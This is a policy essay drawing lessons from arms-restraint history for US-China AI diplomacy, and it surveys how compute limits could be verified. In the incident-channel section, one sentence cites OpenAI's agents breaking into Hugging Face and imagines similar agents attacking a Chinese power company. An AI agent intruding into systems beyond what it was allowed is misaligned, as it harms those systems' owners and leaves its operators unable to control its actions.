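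Although anyone could count the ships in German yards, the British Admiralty suspected Germany of stockpiling guns and armour to finish ships early. It warned that Germany might have 17 modern capital ships by spring 1912, but Germany had only nine. A government that can count its rival's data centres but not the chips in storage could make a similar mistake.

### Nuclear tests

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a long series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so it gave up little by stopping. The Americans went ahead with their tests, and the Soviet Union started again that autumn. Talks on a test ban then opened in Geneva, and by early November the two countries and Britain had all stopped testing, without a treaty or inspections.

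The pause lasted nearly three years. The Soviet Union broke it on 1 September 1961, a day or two after announcing that it would, and exploded more than 50 devices in about two months. Its scientists must have prepared many of these tests while the diplomats were still talking. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks, but did not begin a full series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

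A pause in AI training carries the same risk if one country keeps its chips and research teams ready to restart and the other lets them go. A country can reduce this risk by keeping its teams together during the pause, for example by having them work on safety research.

The 1963 test ban covered only the tests each side could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Small underground tests were too hard to distinguish from earthquakes without inspections. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three at most, so the treaty left underground tests out.

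### Biological weapons

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. It gave up very little, because germs act slowly and can infect the army that uses them, and American nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. A cheap weapon that killed huge numbers of people would mainly have helped poorer countries, so the United States also had good reason to discourage everyone from building one.

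The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected to Britain.

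Ken Alibek, another senior Biopreparat scientist, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their old sites in December 1991. Nixon's step did not reassure the people who most needed reassuring, because they could not see that it had been carried out. It was still a good decision, because the United States did not need the weapons, even with the Soviets cheating.

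### Withdrawals and satellites

On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. He invited Moscow to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two had signed a treaty on long-range weapons that July, after nine years of negotiations.

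Conditions were unusually good for cuts. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so the American weapons in Europe had little purpose left, and a failed coup in August had made both governments worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. Neither side allowed inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Even so, the two countries took thousands of weapons out of service.

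In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would stop destroying satellites in missile tests. A Russian test five months earlier had left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States gave up little by making this promise, because it had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it kept other ways to disable one. That December, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution asking every state to make the same promise, but Russia and China voted against it.

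No country is known to have carried out such a test in the three years after Harris spoke. Her promise may have had little to do with this, since the tests were always rare and the debris endangers everyone's satellites. But other countries could make the same promise without trusting anyone, because radar would quickly pick up the debris from any test.

### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to begin without betting everything on the other. He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. It works roughly like this:

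1. A country announces that it will take a series of steps to reduce tension, and invites its rival to respond with steps of its own.
2. It takes a small step on the date it announced, in a form its rival can check.
3. It carries on for a while even if it gets no answer.
4. If the rival responds, it takes bigger steps. If the rival exploits a step, it does just enough to cancel the rival's gain.
5. It keeps the weapons it needs to deter an attack throughout.

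Osgood recommended a series of concessions because a suspicious rival can easily explain away one as a trick or a sign of weakness, but will find it harder to dismiss several made as promised.

By starting with a small step, a country can learn how its rival responds while risking less. Suppose the country loses 1 point if its rival ignores the step and gains 4 points if the rival matches it. The step is worth taking if the chance of a match is above 20 percent. A step ten times as large has the same threshold, because the loss and the gain both grow tenfold, but the country would lose 10 points instead of 1 if its rival ignored it.

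The best-known real example came in June 1963, when Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as others did not. Amitai Etzioni's *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) describes how the Soviet Union then reduced its jamming of Western broadcasts and how each side dropped objections to what the other wanted at the United Nations. The test ban followed within two months. Kennedy's speech was not the only cause, because the recent Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments and they had been discussing a test ban for years.

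Restraint worked best when the country could accept its rival not reciprocating, when the rival could see what the country had done, and when the rival already wanted something similar. Britain's rival could see the British cuts but didn't want similar ones. Bush could accept a lack of response, and his rival wanted similar steps, which seems to have been enough even without inspections. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and they all involve weapons with less civilian value than AI.

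### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries' talks on AI began in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and authorised discussions between officials. Those discussions took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

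Biden and Xi still reached an understanding in Peru that November. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes a narrower promise that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The narrower version matches the White House's wording at the time and would let AI analyse warnings of an attack. That could matter a great deal to an officer in Petrov's position, who has minutes to decide whether to trust a computer's warning.

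Jake Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but the team didn't seem very interested. That changed in spring 2026 because the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, officials discussed reviving plans for an emergency channel. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the Beijing and Washington summits.

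Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session of the new AI dialogue in September 2026, shortly before Xi came to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the session was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in the trade talks means senior negotiators discuss it regularly, but also makes it easier for either side to exchange safety measures for concessions on tariffs or chips.

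At the Washington summit, Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" where China writes "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on its term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept to "artificial intelligence". American officials use "SI" for AI in general, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" need not be about superintelligence.

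The governments' accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more seriously. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described a weaker rule, that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Unlike the first, this rule might not apply to a single drone strike.

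The Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI always under human control, as Global Times (2026) reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now, the agreement rests on an American official's account of a conversation, which may still be accurate, since Chinese officers have told Scharre that they want people to keep supervising AI.

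Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* says this would be their fourth meeting since May. Tariffs may take up much of the meeting, because the trade truce runs out in January.

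### What they left out

The two governments have announced no limits on how fast either develops AI, how much compute it uses or which models it releases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Even the incident channel lacks basic details. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked who would answer at each end and what counts as an incident, which could mean a stolen model, an AI hacking attack or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it.

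The channel could be useful even if the two governments trust each other little. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might reasonably suspect the American government. American officials could quickly call, share the agents' logs and help stop the agents, though the call would not prove that the attack was an accident. Washington could take what Osgood would consider a small first step by making American companies report such incidents, and starting to warn Beijing about them, before China agreed to do the same.

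The two militaries are also talking more. In Washington in early November they discussed crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month they discussed unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They have not finished an agreement on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree about it. Scharre's proposed rules for autonomous ships and drones would fit into these talks, though the public accounts do not mention them.

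Both governments have meanwhile made it harder to believe they want to hold back. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips two weeks earlier, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of suppressing Chinese AI, and that Beijing put its own export controls on advanced robots. Osgood would have expected each side to give the other's actions more weight than its statements.

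### What inspectors could see

Whether the two countries could go further depends partly on what each can check about the other. Large data centres are the easiest to see, because satellite pictures show their buildings, cooling equipment and power supply. Epoch AI already uses such pictures, along with building permits, to estimate the capacity of American sites.

A big training run needs a big site. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the number of chips needed to finish such a run in that time is about:

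10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

With cooling, these would use around 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. Hiding a new site of that size would be hard, but using an existing data centre for a secret run would be easier.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit over time. At the rate of improvement Scharre gives, a developer could match today's 32,000-chip run with about 4,500 chips after two years.

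Few factories make advanced chips, so governments could register each new chip as it leaves the factory. Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of how many chips smugglers have brought into China differ by 1.3 million H100 equivalents, enough for about 40 runs of this size at once.

Timing a signal can help to prove where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the signal, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country its chips were in. That makes location checks one of the more mature methods, but they cannot show what a chip is computing, and a government that owned the chips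 might be able to tamper with them.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed detecting forbidden training runs by having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would take the snapshots from a random sample of chips and compare them with the developer's records, rerunning short stretches of training to check that the records were genuine. If a country secretly used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The method works only if inspectors know about all the country's chips.

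Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining six methods so that anyone cheating would have to evade several at once. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues say engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies.

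*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing an AI chip and a secure processor in a tamper-proof case. The processor would let the chip run only work that followed agreed rules, and could prove that it had done so without revealing a company's secrets. Such a device would suit rivals very well, but the paper describes only a design.

Amodei's 2026 proposal to place evaluators inside each company needs no new hardware. The evaluators could see what a training run was for, which satellites and meters cannot show. But China has little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies, and neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its best laboratories. The evaluators would help the US government enforce its own rules more than they would reassure China.

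**Small models and military software.** Monitoring might have to extend to small clusters. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about 500 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²², which is enough to train a small language model. The software that guides a drone to its target needs far less computing.

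Inspectors could not find every small model, and a new training method can fit in an email. Military use is no easier to verify, because an army could remove the human check on its weapons with a software update after the inspectors left.

| What to check | Main method | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite pictures and power use | In use |
| Location of new chips | Registers and signal timing | Early products, unproven against a hostile owner |
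| Size of a training run | Snapshots, sampling and monitoring devices | Small experiments and designs |
| Purpose of a training run | Resident inspectors or secure processors | Inspectors possible now if governments allow them, processors still designs |
| Small models and military software | Spying, interviews and whistleblowers | No reliable technical method |

### Which steps suit AI

Of the four ways to step back, spending less is the worst signal, because a rival cannot tell why the spending fell. Britain published its naval budget, but it made the cut partly to pay for social reform, so Germany had no reason to see it as an offer.

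Slowing the deployment of military AI is more like giving up biological weapons, because a rival cannot easily check that a country has done it. A country should therefore do it only where it makes sense even if the rival does not follow. Testing weapons properly before using them meets that standard, and so does keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Requiring human approval in a very fast air or cyber battle might not, because a country could lose if it kept that promise and its enemy did not.

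Slower training is more like the test moratorium. A rival could see some of it, and a country that kept its chips and staff could restart quickly. But the rival could keep preparing in secret, and Kennedy's experience suggests that a long pause without inspections is unwise. A cut of a few months with a fixed end date is safer, especially if the government explains in advance what would make it extend the cut or end it.

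Delaying releases most resembles the satellite promise, because it requires fairly little sacrifice and is easy to see. It does little to reduce the danger from models that companies use internally, so it works better as a first step than as a complete policy.

Washington could, for example, announce that for six months American companies will test any model with strong hacking skills for an extra 60 days before releasing it, and invite Beijing to have Chinese companies hold back the weights of similar models. If they did, Washington could extend the period and then offer a short limit on training, with inspections. If they published the weights anyway, American companies would have lost some sales, but Chinese laboratories would also have waited 60 days longer for new American models to learn from.
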